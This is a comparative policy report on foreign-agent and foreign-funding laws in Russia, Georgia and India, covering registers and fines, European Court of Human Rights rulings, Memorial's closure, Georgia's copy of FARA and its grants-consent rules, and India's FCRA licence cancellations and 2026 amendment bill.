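On 10 June Putin signed a separate law on people who have left the country. Political Prisoners Memorial's *Barometer of Repression* (2026), a quarterly review by a project that lists Russia's political prisoners, reports that since 1 September officials have been able to bring administrative cases against people abroad for 12 offences, including breaches of the foreign-agent rules. It also reports that a judge can seize property before ruling on the case and without telling the owner, even if the property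 is worth more than the fine. A foreign agent in Berlin who omits a disclaimer could lose control of a flat in Moscow over a fine of 50,000 roubles.

### The size of the register

The list had 336 entries when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and 769 two years later. By 20 November 2026 the ministry had added 1,304 people and organisations since the law began, 179 of them in 2026, according to Life.ru's *Сумма штрафов для иноагентов в России превысила 14,8 млн рублей за год* (2026), which relies on the newspaper Izvestia. It had also removed 263, which would leave 1,041 on the register. News reports often give only the larger figure. The ministry added the online magazine Rabkor and four people on 27 November, and four more on 4 December.

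Fines against foreign agents are growing faster than the number of recorded violations. From January to September 2026 Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, filed 189 violation reports against foreign agents, 7.4 per cent more than a year earlier. The fines rose by 72 per cent to more than 14.8 million roubles, or from about 49,000 to roughly 78,000 roubles per report. In April a court fined the best-known defendant, the rapper Alisher Morgenshtern, 7 million roubles in a criminal case over missing foreign-agent labels, and in June, after an appeal, another court raised this to 8.2 million, according to Sostav's *Роскомнадзор оштрафовал иноагентов почти на 15 млн рублей с начала года* (2026). He is also banned from running websites for three years.

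Criminal cases were rare before the war. EUAA reports that at least 32 people were facing charges of evading a foreign agent's duties in December 2024, and that investigators had opened 29 of those cases that year. One human-rights lawyer, interviewed by the agency in October 2025 just as the threshold for prosecution fell, estimated that at least a quarter of all foreign agents faced criminal charges of some kind.

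### Russia's defence of the law

Russian officials say the law only requires foreign agents to inform the public of their status, and that they may otherwise work freely. They also say that American law is harsher and that anyone can easily leave the register. In 2020 the sponsors of the criminal penalties said their aim was "openness and transparency." Putin said at an economic forum in 2023 that no one prevents critics from speaking inside Russia and that those who left had made their own decision.

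This account fitted the 2012 law better than it fits the current one. Abramenko rejects the account but recalls that many organisations continued to operate under the label at first. Today a foreign agent may not teach, advertise, organise a public event or run for a city council. The public would learn just as much from a list of foreign agents without these bans.

The ministry has removed 263 people and groups from the register, so officials are right that some leave it. But Abramenko writes that for an organisation, removal almost always means closure. For example, according to its notice of 4 December, the ministry removed the Centre for Gender Studies in Ivanovo because the centre had been liquidated.

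The domestic-violence centre Nasiliu.net shows how the restrictions work together. Its founder, Anna Rivina, said the centre lost its events and then its educational work, while more people became afraid to approach it and more services refused to help. It lost its donations from within Russia in September 2025 and announced the next month that it would close.

### The European Court's two judgments

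The European Court of Human Rights first ruled on the law on 14 June 2022, in *Ecodefence and Others v. Russia*, in which 73 NGOs complained that the law violated their freedom of association. By then Alexandra Koroleva, the director of the environmental group Ecodefence, had fled Russia, where she faced criminal charges after the group refused to register and did not pay its fines.

The Court first considered the quality of the law and found that Russian officials had interpreted "political activity" so widely and unpredictably that it covered work in the supposedly exempt fields. The term "foreign funding" was no clearer, because the law did not limit the amount or purpose of the money, and officials could rely on a very remote link to a foreign source. Russian courts had not corrected this. The groups could not foresee how the law would affect them and had no effective protection against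 arbitrary decisions.

The Court then considered whether the restrictions were necessary in a democratic society. It found the "foreign agent" label unjustified and harmful, because the public associated the phrase with spies and traitors and Russia had not shown that foreign money put these groups under foreign control. The Court held that Russia had not justified the extra reports and audits either. The government had argued that NGOs could raise money within Russia instead, but the Court replied that groups acting as watchdogs over the state need to be free to draw on varied sources, partly because this helps keep them independent. It also found the fines and criminal penalties disproportionate.

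In *Kobaliya and Others v. Russia* (22 October 2024), the Court ruled on 107 joined applications from organisations, media outlets and individuals. By then the law imposed many more restrictions. The Court found that the label was stigmatising and misleading, and that the authorities applied the law in an overly broad and unpredictable way. It found violations of freedom of expression, freedom of association and the right to private life. It also went further than in 2022 on motive, concluding that the legislation was meant to punish and intimidate rather than to meet a need for transparency or a genuine concern about national security.

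Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on 16 September 2022, and the Court can rule only on events up to that date. Law 255-FZ took effect in December 2022, so someone whom the ministry lists today for "foreign influence" cannot take the case to Strasbourg, although the Court's reasoning about vague terms applies even more strongly to the newer definition. Human Rights Watch maintains that both judgments still bind Russia, including the duty to amend its legislation. Russia also remains a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that protects the same freedoms.

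### Undesirable organisations

A 2015 law lets the prosecutor's office declare any foreign or international organisation "undesirable" if it believes the organisation undermines Russia's security, defence or constitutional order. Unlike a foreign agent, which may legally exist in Russia, an undesirable organisation must stop all work there, and Russians who stay involved with it can face administrative and then criminal penalties. Giving money to a foreign agent is risky but often legal, while helping an undesirable organisation is an offence, even outside Russia.

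Officials use the "foreign agent" and "undesirable organisation" statuses together. An organisation can hold both, as The Moscow Times does. Contact with an undesirable organisation is also a common reason for designating a person a foreign agent. The ministry cited a connection of this kind in ten of the twelve cases from 20 November and 4 December 2026.

A third status, "extremist", requires a court ruling and carries heavier sentences. The Free Russia Foundation, which Natalia Arno and other Russian émigrés founded in Washington in 2014, was declared undesirable in 2019 and extremist in 2024, according to Kommersant. The ministry added Arno herself to the register of foreign agents on 4 December 2026. Because the foundation was already banned, this status, the mildest of the three, probably made little difference to its work in Russia, but it requires Arno personally to file reports and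 label what she writes.

### Memorial

Memorial has gone through all of these procedures. The physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov and others founded it in 1989 to research Soviet political repression, and it later documented abuses in Chechnya and kept lists of political prisoners. In 2019 it was fined several million roubles for social media posts without the label, and it raised money from the public to pay. From March 2021 some of its staff also put the disclaimer on their personal accounts, because nobody could tell them exactly where the law required it. One of its lawyers compared this to sewing on a yellow star.

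Despite this caution, prosecutors asked for the organisation's closure, mainly over missing labels. In December 2021 the Supreme Court ordered the liquidation of International Memorial, and the next day the Moscow City Court did the same to the Memorial Human Rights Centre. The European Court told Russia to suspend the closures while it considered *Ecodefence*, but Russian courts rejected the appeals in February and April 2022. In its judgment that June, the European Court found that the dissolution had violated Memorial's freedom of association. Later that year Memorial shared the Nobel Peace Prize.

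Many of Memorial's staff carried on without a legal entity, and in 2023 supporters set up an international association in Switzerland. In 2025 the Justice Ministry individually designated dozens of Memorial's members as foreign agents. On 9 February 2026 the Prosecutor General's Office declared the Swiss association and a German one, Zukunft Memorial, undesirable.

On 27 March the ministry asked the Supreme Court to ban an "International Public Movement Memorial" as extremist. The court agreed on 9 April, after a single closed hearing from which it excluded Memorial's lawyers, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026). The case file was top secret. Memorial said no structure by that name existed, so it could not have known which people or activities the ban would cover. The ministry claimed to have identified 196 "active participants". Taking part in an extremist organisation, or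 financing one, carries up to 12 years in prison.

Under the foreign-agent law, people could still read Memorial's work if it carried the label. OC Media's *Russia labels Memorial ‘extremist organisation’* reports that after the ruling, Memorial's lawyers advised people in Russia to delete bookmarks to its websites, unsubscribe from its mailing lists and stop using search engines to find its material. They warned that a donation, a repost or even a "like" might lead to prosecution.

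On 4 June 2026 officials added 36 organisations to the federal list of extremists, apparently based on the April ruling. They included Memorial's regional history groups, its political prisoners project, and OVD-Info, which had been a partner of the Memorial Human Rights Centre. Human Rights Watch reports that OVD-Info has given legal help to tens of thousands of people since 2011 and has helped more than 2,300 applicants win cases at the European Court. OVD-Info said it would continue its work.

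## Georgia's three laws on foreign funding, 2024 to 2026

In two years, Georgia's ruling party, Georgian Dream, used three laws to build most of the system of control that Russia took ten years to develop from its disclosure law. The first, in 2024, required groups with foreign funding to register, and most of them refused. In April 2025 parliament added a copy of the American FARA, with prison sentences of up to five years. It also amended an older law on grants in April 2025 and March 2026, so that the government now decides which foreign grants a group may receive.

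### The 2024 law and the refusal to register

Parliament first took up two bills on foreign influence in March 2023 and dropped them after mass protests. In April 2024 Georgian Dream brought one of them back. Its parliamentary leader said only the label had changed, from "agents of foreign influence" to "organisation pursuing the interests of a foreign power". The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, gives this account in its *Urgent Opinion on the Law on Transparency of Foreign Influence* (2024). Parliament passed the law on 14 May while the Commission was still working on its opinion, and a week later the Commission "strongly" recommended repeal, according to the Council of Europe's *Georgia should repeal the Law on Transparency of Foreign Influence* (2024).

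Human Rights Watch (2026) interviewed 15 Georgian activists, lawyers and NGO leaders about what followed. Under the law, a "foreign power" includes any foreign citizen and any organisation not established under Georgian law. A village library that got a quarter of its income from a Danish charity would have to register as "serving the interests of a foreign power". Refusing to register costs 25,000 lari (about 9,330 dollars) a year. The Justice Ministry can demand a group's records and register a group without its consent.

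Georgian groups resisted the law together. While the bill was still in parliament, 126 NGOs and media organisations suspended cooperation with the government until it dropped the bill. Later, 136 organisations jointly challenged the law at the European Court of Human Rights, and only three of them registered, according to the Georgian Young Lawyers' Association (GYLA), one of the country's main legal-aid groups. By January 2026 the register held 385 of Georgia's 3,987 active non-commercial organisations, just under 10 per cent, though the total includes groups with too little foreign money to have to register.

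Most of those who refused to register said the label was degrading, and untrue because they set their own priorities. A disability-rights group considered registering, but then found that the ministry wanted personal and medical data about the people it helped. "We had no legal right to disclose such information," its representative said. The group could not have obeyed both the duty to register and the duty to keep that data confidential, and an instruction to follow the law would not have settled which one to break.

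The government did little to punish the refusal under the 2024 law, and by February 2026 it had harsher laws to use. As of 20 February, it had not fined any organisation for failing to register, according to an expert appointed by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE).

### An "exact analogue" of FARA

The main reason given in the note accompanying the 2025 bill was that the 2024 law had failed, because most NGOs with large foreign funding preferred its penalties to registering. The note called "an exact analogue" of FARA the best remedy. The *Opinion on the Law of Georgia "Foreign Agents Registration Act"* (2025), by the Expert Council on NGO Law, a panel attached to the Council of Europe, found that the note gave no evidence for its claim that foreign aid was financing revolution in Georgia. Parliament passed the Act on 1 April 2025 without public consultation,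 and the president, Mikheil Kavelashvili, signed it the same day. The 2024 law stayed in force, so one group could have to register under both.

The Act copies FARA closely. Its ten substantive articles cover the same subjects as FARA in the same order, and it regulates material that agents send by "any means or instrumentality of interstate or foreign commerce", a phrase from American federal law. The official English version, the Parliament of Georgia's *Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2025), does differ from FARA in several places, though some of the differences may come from the translation.

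| Provision | American Act | Georgian Act |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign financing | Matters when an agent takes instructions from an intermediary whom a foreign principal finances | Comes after the whole list of relationships, so it can describe the agent itself |
| "Political activities" | Attempts to influence officials or the public, including about a foreign government's interests | The same kind of attempts, plus "any activity originating from" a foreign government's interests |
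| General exemption | Work "not serving predominantly a foreign interest" | Work "not serving predominantly the interests of a foreign country" |
| Good causes | Religious, academic, scientific and artistic work | The same, plus charitable work |
| Court orders | The Attorney General may ask a court for an order | The enforcing body may apply, and the court "shall order" the person to stop or comply |
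| Maximum fine in the Act | 10,000 dollars | 10,000 lari (about 3,700 dollars) |

The first difference probably matters most. The Expert Council and Human Rights Watch read the Georgian sentence as making foreign financing one of the relationships that can make someone an agent. On that reading, the Act brings back the 2024 law's funding test in a text that was supposed to be taken from American law. The sentence also allows a narrower reading, in which financing is an additional condition, and a court that wanted to protect NGOs could adopt it.

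The wider definition of political activities also removes FARA's requirement that the person at least expect or intend to influence someone. A German-funded language course arguably "originates from" German cultural policy even if nobody who teaches it wants to influence anything.

The Georgian Act's exemptions, however, are more generous than the American Act's. A clinic funded by a private foundation in Paris does charitable work and serves no foreign country's interests, so on paper it qualifies for two exemptions. The US Justice Department, by contrast, has recently refused the general exemption to people working for private foreign organisations.

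### From labels to permission

Parliament amended the Law on Grants in the same month as it passed the copy of FARA, before anyone had had a chance to refuse the new register. Foreign donors now needed the government's approval before awarding a grant, and a group that accepted one without approval owed a fine of twice the amount. Georgian groups had shown that they could refuse to register, but the approval rule does not depend on their cooperation, because few donors or banks will knowingly send money that the recipient may not legally accept. A decree added that grants must fit "the government's program, key strategic documents, and the state's interests". In June 2025 parliament extended the approval rule to some technical and expert assistance.

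The amendments of 4 March 2026 went after most of the remaining routes. ICNL's *Amendments to Georgia’s Law on Grants and Related Legislation* (2026) explains how they widened the word "grant", which can now include:

- payment for services or expertise, if the work aims to influence the state or any part of society;
- money that a foreign organisation sends to its own Georgian office, unless the office uses it for business;
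- money for an organisation registered abroad whose work essentially concerns Georgia;
- general funding that a group could potentially use to influence policy, even if it has not done so.

Anyone who receives or uses a foreign grant without consent can now go to prison for up to six years, even if they have not been fined before, and a court can liquidate an organisation for the same offence. The rule also applied to older grants, and groups had until 4 April to ask for permission to spend what was left of them.

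Several of the new offences depend on the term "activity on a political issue related to Georgia". It covers anything that aims to influence the government or any part of society on domestic or foreign policy, as well as any activity that "derives from" a foreign government's interests. This is nearly the same as the definition of political activities in Georgia's copy of FARA. American law uses that definition to help decide who must file a registration statement, while Georgia's grants law uses its version to help decide who needs the government's permission and who can be guilty of a crime without it.

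A group that had accepted both labels and filed every report would still need consent for its next grant. Evading this rule became riskier in January 2026, when parliament set a sentence of 9 to 12 years for laundering money connected with political activity. Human Rights Watch warns that the authorities could treat an unapproved grant as illicit income and bring that charge.

### What the authorities have done with the laws

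The Anti-Corruption Bureau, a state agency, enforced both the copy of FARA and the grants law until March 2026. In June 2025 it obtained almost identical court orders requiring eight prominent organisations to hand over large amounts of legal, financial and personal information. The head of the bureau said the inspections would assess the "purpose" of the groups' work. Later that summer the bureau wrote to at least seven organisations, demanded to know why they had not registered as foreign agents, and warned them of criminal liability. Five told Human Rights Watch that they had replied with detailed arguments that the Act did not cover them. They got no answer. The Georgian Act has no equivalent of the advisory opinion that an American group can request from the Justice Department if it is unsure whether FARA applies.

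Starting in September 2025, the bureau used the grants law to demand 18 months of records from about 100 organisations, including personal data about the people they served. Dozens went to court and lost. Grlz Wave, a queer feminist media platform, paid a lawyer 2,000 dollars to answer one demand and returned money to several donors to stay outside the foreign-agent law. At the end of 2025, that law's register listed 12 agents.

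The State Audit Office took over both laws on 2 March 2026. By 1 June it had opened proceedings against one organisation, so inspections seem to have slowed just as the penalties rose. There may have been less left to inspect. A research group in Georgia found that of 114 community organisations active in 2024, only 37 were still operating in 2025. GYLA suspended its free legal aid after the March amendments. The United States also cut its foreign aid sharply in 2025, so the laws are unlikely to explain the whole decline.

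The most damaging measure, the freezing of 12 groups' accounts in 2025, used none of the three laws. The authorities froze the accounts of five groups in March and seven in August as part of a criminal investigation into alleged "sabotage" during the protests that began in 2024. Some of the first five had paid protesters' fines. A representative of another group said the judge had justified the freeze by citing the group's purchase of "30 gas masks and protective goggles, as well as several flags". The representative said these were for staff who monitored or peacefully attended the protests. One of the 12 had enough money to work until the end of 2026 but could not use it. By July 2026 prosecutors had not charged any NGO or its representatives in the investigation.

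The government told Human Rights Watch that it received 222 grant applications between April 2025 and June 2026. It approved 177 and rejected 10, and 35 were still under review. The rejection rate was below 5 per cent, but the 35 undecided applications accounted for about 40 per cent of the money, and a group can run out of funds while it waits. The figures also leave out grants that nobody applied for. Many donors stopped funding Georgian groups directly after the law passed, and Knowledge Café, a community centre, turned down equipment for robotics workshops to avoid attention.

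Refused projects include a British embassy plan to support four groups monitoring the 2025 municipal elections and an LGBT rights organisation's health project for marginalised communities. The speaker of parliament, Shalva Papuashvili, had publicly called the embassy project the funding of "extremism, hatred, and propaganda". The LGBT rights organisation's director said the authorities gave no explanation, and the rules do not require them to give detailed reasons.

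Nobody appears to have gone on trial under the three laws so far. Human Rights Watch's *Georgia* (2026), a statement from 4 December, describes the criminal penalties but mentions no case in which prosecutors have used them. Courts are trying opposition politicians for a separate offence, helping a foreign power in hostile activity, according to *Власти отреагируют на антиправительственные шаги политиков* (2026), a July report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Georgia. On suspicion of the same offence, the security service has questioned human-rights defenders who spoke to the BBC about police use of toxic agents at demonstrations. In April 2026 it questioned Georgia's former public defender, Ucha Nanuashvili, for giving information to the OSCE's expert.

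### The government's case and the Venice Commission's answer

Georgian officials say they want to show the public who pays for political activity and to stop foreign powers from directing it. Prime Minister Irakli Kobakhidze told the OSCE's expert that the government approves grants without "political content", and the 177 approvals give that claim some support. According to Sputnik Georgia, he thanked the US Justice Department on 17 September 2026 for stressing the importance of transparency, the day after it issued its public reminder about FARA.

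The same day, Kobakhidze announced that Georgia would close its state grants agency by the end of the year. The agency had funded NGOs from the national budget since February 2025. In remarks that Sputnik Georgia published, he made the much broader claim that NGOs are an artificial phenomenon whose only purpose could be for one state to interfere in another. No disclosure could satisfy an official who believed that. The closure also weakens Russia's argument in Strasbourg that groups cut off from foreign money can look for support at home.

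The Venice Commission had already considered the comparison with FARA in its second opinion, in October 2025. Civil.ge's *Venice Commission Slams Georgia’s Foreign Funding Laws, Calls for Repeal, Revision* quotes the Commission: "What matters is not only the statutory text". The Commission said that legal principles, case law and institutions matter too, so the Georgian Act's similarity to FARA could not show that it met international standards.

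FARA's wording is almost as broad as the Georgian Act's, but for a long time it did not reach most nonprofits, because prosecutions were rare and one exemption was read generously. Georgia copied the statute without these restraints and gave enforcement to a bureau that the Commission found had too much discretion and too little independence. The restraints are not guaranteed in the United States either, as the Justice Department's recent opinions show.

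The two Acts also operate in different conditions. An American NGO can usually raise money at home and can take a foreign grant without asking the government. Many Georgian groups depend on foreign donors, so the same definition covers a far larger share of them, and the grants law and the 2024 law also apply. The Commission therefore assessed the laws together. An AI checking the claim of an "exact analogue" would have to read those two laws as well.

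According to Civil.ge, the Commission accepted a ban on foreign in-kind support for political parties as a choice Georgia was entitled to make. It called for the repeal of the copy of FARA and of a ban on foreign funding for broadcasters, and for the repeal or thorough revision of the consent rule for grants. The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission publishes Opinion on the Law of Georgia* gives one reason for changing the consent rule, which is that the amendments contained no clear and objective criteria for refusing a grant. Five months after the opinion, parliament made it a crime to take such a grant without consent.

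In 2023 the speaker of parliament asked the Commission to review the first bills, then withdrew them. This time a committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly made the request. Levan Makhashvili, who chairs parliament's committee on European integration, answered that his party had "not sought the commission's opinion", according to JAMnews.

### Three cases in Strasbourg

Georgia still belongs to the Council of Europe, so it is bound by the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which Russia no longer accepts. The Court has not yet ruled on any of the three main cases. One of them, *Georgian Young Lawyers' Association and Others v. Georgia*, challenges the 2024 law, and the Venice Commission has submitted a brief in it. According to JAMnews' *Venice Commission seeks role in Strasbourg review of “anti-democratic” Georgian laws*, the Commission considers that the overlapping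 laws together place a disproportionate burden on people who monitor democracy and human rights.

Three organisations and their heads brought the second case, which concerns the copy of FARA, in 2025, according to Apsny.ge's *GYLA* (2026). The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, Michael O'Flaherty, published his comments on the case on 8 September 2026. He told the Court that the Act creates a system of control "comparable in intrusiveness" to the Russian laws it has already condemned, according to The Messenger's *Council of Europe Rights Commissioner Challenges Georgia's Foreign Agents Law* (2026). He also argued that the Act appears to have the ulterior purpose of discouraging civil society.

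The third case, brought by five of the groups with frozen accounts, also centres on motive. Papuashvili called the groups lawbreakers when the Court began to examine the case in June, according to Sputnik Georgia. Human Rights Watch has asked the Court to consider whether the authorities froze the accounts to address financial misconduct or to suppress critics. Article 18 of the European Convention prohibits states from restricting rights for purposes the Convention does not allow. A ruling for the groups might still come too late to save them. Human Rights Watch found that many organisations in Azerbaijan could not resume work even after the authorities unfroze their accounts, because their donors had withdrawn and their staff had dispersed.

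## India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act and the cancellation of NGO licences

India has required government approval for foreign grants since 1976, and Georgia since 2025. Under India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act (FCRA), groups may accept a foreign donation only with a certificate or a one-off permission from the Ministry of Home Affairs. Unlike Russian law, the act does not label groups that receive foreign money. A group without a certificate or permission can still publish, hold meetings and raise money in India.

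### Permission since 1976

When the Indian parliament debated the bill that became the 1976 Act, it considered banning all foreign donations, requiring the government's permission for them, or only requiring recipients to report them. It chose permission, according to the Supreme Court of India's judgment on later amendments, *Noel Harper v. Union of India* (2022). Sriram (2026) notes in *The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Bill, 2026*, a brief from PRS Legislative Research, an Indian institute that analyses bills, that registration under the 1976 Act had no time limit. A new Act, passed in 2010 and in force since May 2011, introduced registration certificates that last five years. A group without one can ask for permission to receive a particular grant from a particular donor.

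The 2010 Act bans all foreign donations to election candidates, legislators, judges, political parties, companies that broadcast news, and the owners, editors and columnists of registered newspapers. An Indian newspaper therefore cannot replace lost advertising with a grant from a foreign foundation.

Other applicants must meet a long list of conditions. They must have "undertaken reasonable activity" for the benefit of society, and none of their office bearers may be under prosecution for any offence, so a pending charge against one trustee disqualifies a charity. The ministry must also judge that the money is unlikely to harm India's security, its economic interests, harmony between communities or "the public interest".

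The ministry can cancel a group's certificate if the group made false statements, breached the Act or its rules, or went two years without reasonable activity, or if the ministry believes the public interest requires cancellation. It must hear the group first, and the group can appeal to a High Court. A group whose certificate is cancelled cannot apply again for three years.

### The "political" ground

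The 1976 Act let political organisations other than parties accept foreign money with permission. The 2010 Act barred them from accepting it, and the government's rules defined such organisations broadly. One rule covered groups of farmers, workers or students that advanced their members' "political interests". Another covered any organisation that habitually used strikes, road blockades or similar methods in support of public causes.

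The Indian Social Action Forum (INSAF), which campaigned against globalisation and religious sectarianism, challenged these rules. In *Indian Social Action Forum (INSAF) v. Union of India* (2020), the Supreme Court of India agreed that "political interests" was vague and open to misuse. The court kept the rule, because in Indian law the possibility of abuse does not make a provision unconstitutional, but it "read down" both rules, giving them a narrower meaning that the constitution allows. They now apply only to organisations involved in active politics or party politics, and a group that joins a strike in support of citizens' rights, without a political goal, may keep its foreign funding.

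The judgment did not deal with the "public interest" ground, which is as broad as before. An official who can no longer classify a farmers' group as political may still decide that its certificate is against the public interest.

### The 2020 amendments and the *Noel Harper* judgment

In September 2020 parliament tightened the Act in four main ways:

- Foreign donations must first arrive in an account at one branch of the State Bank of India, in New Delhi.
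- A group may not pass foreign money on to another organisation, even one that has its own certificate.
- A group may spend at most 20 per cent of its foreign money on administration, down from 50 per cent, unless the ministry agrees to more.
- The ministry may demand the number from Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, of every office bearer.

The government said that long chains of transfers made money hard to trace and that each group in a chain could keep up to half for administration. If three groups in a row each kept the full half, 12.5 rupees out of every 100 would reach the people the donor meant to help.

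Trustees of charities challenged most of the amendments. One of the charities, the Care and Share Charitable Trust, runs nine schools in the slums of Vijayawada, a city in southern India. The trustees argued that the smallest groups often cannot qualify for a certificate and depend on larger ones for money, training and supervision.

In April 2022 the Court upheld the ban on transfers. It reasoned that nobody has a fundamental right to receive foreign donations, and that a sovereign state could prohibit them altogether. It concluded that Parliament could attach strict conditions, provided these were reasonable and applied to everyone alike. The judges compared foreign donations to an intoxicant that works as a medicine in moderate doses, and said charities remained free to raise money in India.

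They also read the ban narrowly, defining a "transfer" as handing over money without controlling its use or receiving services in return. So a trust may pay another organisation to run a clinic as part of the trust's own programme, but it may not fund that organisation's separate work. The ruling left the 20 per cent cap untouched because the petitioners had not challenged it.

This reasoning is weakest where it moves from a power to ban all foreign donations to a power to regulate them. A city's power to close its parks to all marches doesn't give it the right to admit only those that praise the mayor. The Court's reply that the amendments treat everyone equally holds for a ban on transfers, but not for the ministry's power to refuse or cancel certificates in the public interest, which the petitioners had not challenged.

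ICNL's *Freedom of Association and India's FCRA* (2022) objects that the Court never interpreted the constitutional right to form associations. Two months later, in *Ecodefence*, the European Court of Human Rights rejected Russia's similar argument that NGOs could raise money at home instead.

### What the licence figures show

Sriram's brief counts 14,449 active certificates, 22,498 cancelled ones and 15,212 that the ministry treats as expired. It dates the figures to 15 July 2026, although its footnote records a visit to the ministry's online portal on 6 May. By this count, fewer than three in ten certificates remain active.

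Most of the cancellations are poor evidence of political targeting. The government told parliament in 2020 that it had cancelled more than 19,000 certificates between 2011 and 2019, which is over four fifths of the present total. It said many recipients had failed to file annual returns, keep proper accounts or spend money for the stated purpose. A charity that has stopped operating stops filing returns, and the ministry has good reason to remove it from the list. The period began under a Congress-led coalition and continued under Narendra Modi's government, so no single ruling party is responsible for the large numbers.

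Eight rights groups say in a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2026) that the ministry cancelled many organisations' registrations because of their human-rights work. They name nine organisations, which is enough to raise concern about those nine but is little evidence about the other 22,000 or so. The totals can't settle the matter either way, because if thousands of groups file late, a ministry that wants to silence one of them will usually find a genuine fault. It would be more useful to compare groups that criticise the government with groups that have the same faults but don't criticise it, and neither the government nor the rights groups offer such a comparison.

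### Amnesty India, Oxfam India and the Centre for Policy Research

Amnesty International's Indian branch stopped work in September 2020, after the Enforcement Directorate, India's financial-crime agency, froze its bank accounts. The Home Ministry said Amnesty had received permission under the FCRA only once, in 2000, and that successive governments had since refused its applications. It accused Amnesty's British arm of evading those refusals by sending money to Indian entities as foreign investment. Amnesty India said it had obeyed the law and raised money from Indian donors. It called the freeze a reprisal for its reports on police conduct in the Delhi riots and on Kashmir. Both accounts could be partly true, since officials can choose a politically convenient moment to act on a real breach. Amnesty India had no FCRA certificate, so its closure is not counted among the cancellations.

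The ministry refused to renew Oxfam India's certificate at the end of 2021. In April 2023 it asked the Central Bureau of Investigation to investigate Oxfam India, alleging that the charity had continued to pass foreign money to other organisations after the 2020 ban. Before the ban, the charity could legally make such transfers to any group that also held a certificate. Oxfam India said it had complied with the law and filed its returns.

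The ministry suspended the certificate of the Centre for Policy Research, a prominent think tank in Delhi, in February 2023 and cancelled it in January 2024. One reason it gave was that the centre had used foreign money for current affairs programming. The centre replied that officials were treating the policy reports on its website as news programmes, and called the decision disproportionate.

The ministry's case against the centre is legally the most troubling of these, because the Act's wording on current affairs refers to audio and audiovisual programmes. If published reports on current policy also count, almost any research institute could lose its certificate. The accusation against Oxfam India, by contrast, concerns conduct that the amended Act clearly forbids, and whether it is true depends on bank records.

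### The Rules of June 2026

On 22 June 2026 the Ministry of Home Affairs changed the rules under the Act without a vote in parliament. Its *Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026) took effect on publication. The main changes include registration for specific purposes and areas and a schedule of permitted activities, according to the accounting firm EY's summary, *Foreign Contribution Rules amended revising registration and reporting framework* (2026).

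The schedule may restrict critics more than the old "political" rules did. The ministry's annual report for 2004–05 gave an illustrative list of permitted work, which included free legal aid and ended each category with "any other activities related to the above". According to Human Rights Watch, the new list is closed. It excludes contemporary art with "political or ideological content" and allows teaching about constitutional rights only if it is "strictly non-political". The rights groups argue that this bars foreign money for policy research, campaigning and strategic lawsuits, and that it revives the control over "political" work that the INSAF judgment had limited. The Act also requires the ministry to give notice and record its reasons before declaring an organisation political, but an organisation can fall outside the schedule without either step.

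A group must now name the states where it works, pay a fee for each additional state or purpose, and obtain a new registration before it changes either. Foreign nationals may not hold key positions. Senior staff must disclose everything they publish, even in a personal capacity, and their salaries count towards the 20 per cent cap. Existing groups have one year to comply.

To show "reasonable activity", a group must also spend at least one million rupees of foreign money over two financial years. Sriram gives the example of a village library that costs 400,000 rupees a year to run. If its foreign donations only cover those costs, it spends 800,000 rupees in two years and cannot renew its certificate. The rule therefore pushes a small charity to take more foreign money than it needs, even though the Act is meant to limit foreign influence.

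### The Amendment Bill and the Designated Authority

Under the existing Act, a group that surrenders its certificate or has it cancelled loses whatever it bought or built with foreign money. The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Bill, which the government introduced on 25 March 2026, would extend this to groups whose certificates expire. A Designated Authority would first take over the assets provisionally. If the group did not regain a certificate within a set period, the authority could give the assets to a government department or sell them and pay the proceeds into the national treasury.

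Suppose a charity built a hospital with foreign donations ten years ago, now runs it on Indian money and has let its certificate lapse. Sriram concludes that the authority would take over the hospital, even if Indian donors had paid for part of the building. The charity would then have to apply for the return of any portion it could clearly separate. To keep the hospital, the charity would have to renew its certificate indefinitely, and under the new Rules it could do that only by spending more foreign money.

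In its milder provisions, the Bill cuts the maximum prison sentence under the Act from five years to one and requires the authority to preserve the religious character of any place of worship it takes over.

The government says the Bill would close gaps in administering the Act and ensure that groups use foreign funds only for permitted purposes (Kuruvilla, 2026, *FCRA Bill 2026*). Opposition parties and Christian organisations, which run many schools and hospitals, fear that it will affect minority institutions. After their objections, the lower house sent the Bill to a joint committee of 31 members on 12 August. The committee's chair, Sanjay Jaiswal of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party, said the Bill's main provisions were already in the 2010 law, which a Congress-led government had passed (Kumari, 2026, *FCRA पर सख्ती कम करने के मूड में नहीं सरकार*). He is right about cancelled certificates,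 but parliament added surrendered ones only in 2020, and the Bill would add expired ones.

As of 4 December 2026, the Bill was still with the committee. Republic World's *Parliament's Winter Session From December 21 To 30* (2026) reports that the committee was due to present its findings by the end of the session's first week, and that the government might then take up the Bill. Christian groups had asked the committee to have the Bill withdrawn, while organisations linked to the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh, the Hindu nationalist movement close to the ruling party, wanted stronger provisions.

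India, like Angola, has cited the Financial Action Task Force to justify its restrictions. But in its September 2024 assessment, the task force rated India only partially compliant with its standard on non-profit organisations, partly because the FCRA restricts all groups with foreign funding, regardless of their risk of financing terrorism, according to ICNL's *India’s FCRA Amendment Bill 2026* (2026). Indian officials had classed 7,500 organisations as high-risk but could not show that the classification reflected terrorist financing rather than general financial irregularities. The task force recommended controls aimed at the groups at risk. Its assessment undermines the claim that international standards require the restrictions, but not the government's separate arguments about sovereignty and misspent donations.

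### When a certificate simply runs out

Cancelling a certificate requires an order and a hearing, and the group can appeal. Refusing to renew one requires much less. The ministry ordinarily decides on a renewal within 90 days, but if it takes longer it only has to tell the applicant why. According to Sriram, the Act gives a group no hearing before a refusal and no appeal afterwards. Once its certificate lapses, the group may not accept new foreign money, and the ban on transfers means a partner organisation cannot pass on a grant in the meantime.

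An official who wants to stop a group's work is better off leaving its application unanswered than cancelling its certificate. The group has no order to challenge or accusation to deny, and its staff may leave for other jobs while it waits. The Bill would make such a delay more harmful, because a certificate would cease if the ministry had not renewed it by the expiry date. A charity that applied on time could then lose control of its school because an official had not acted on its application.

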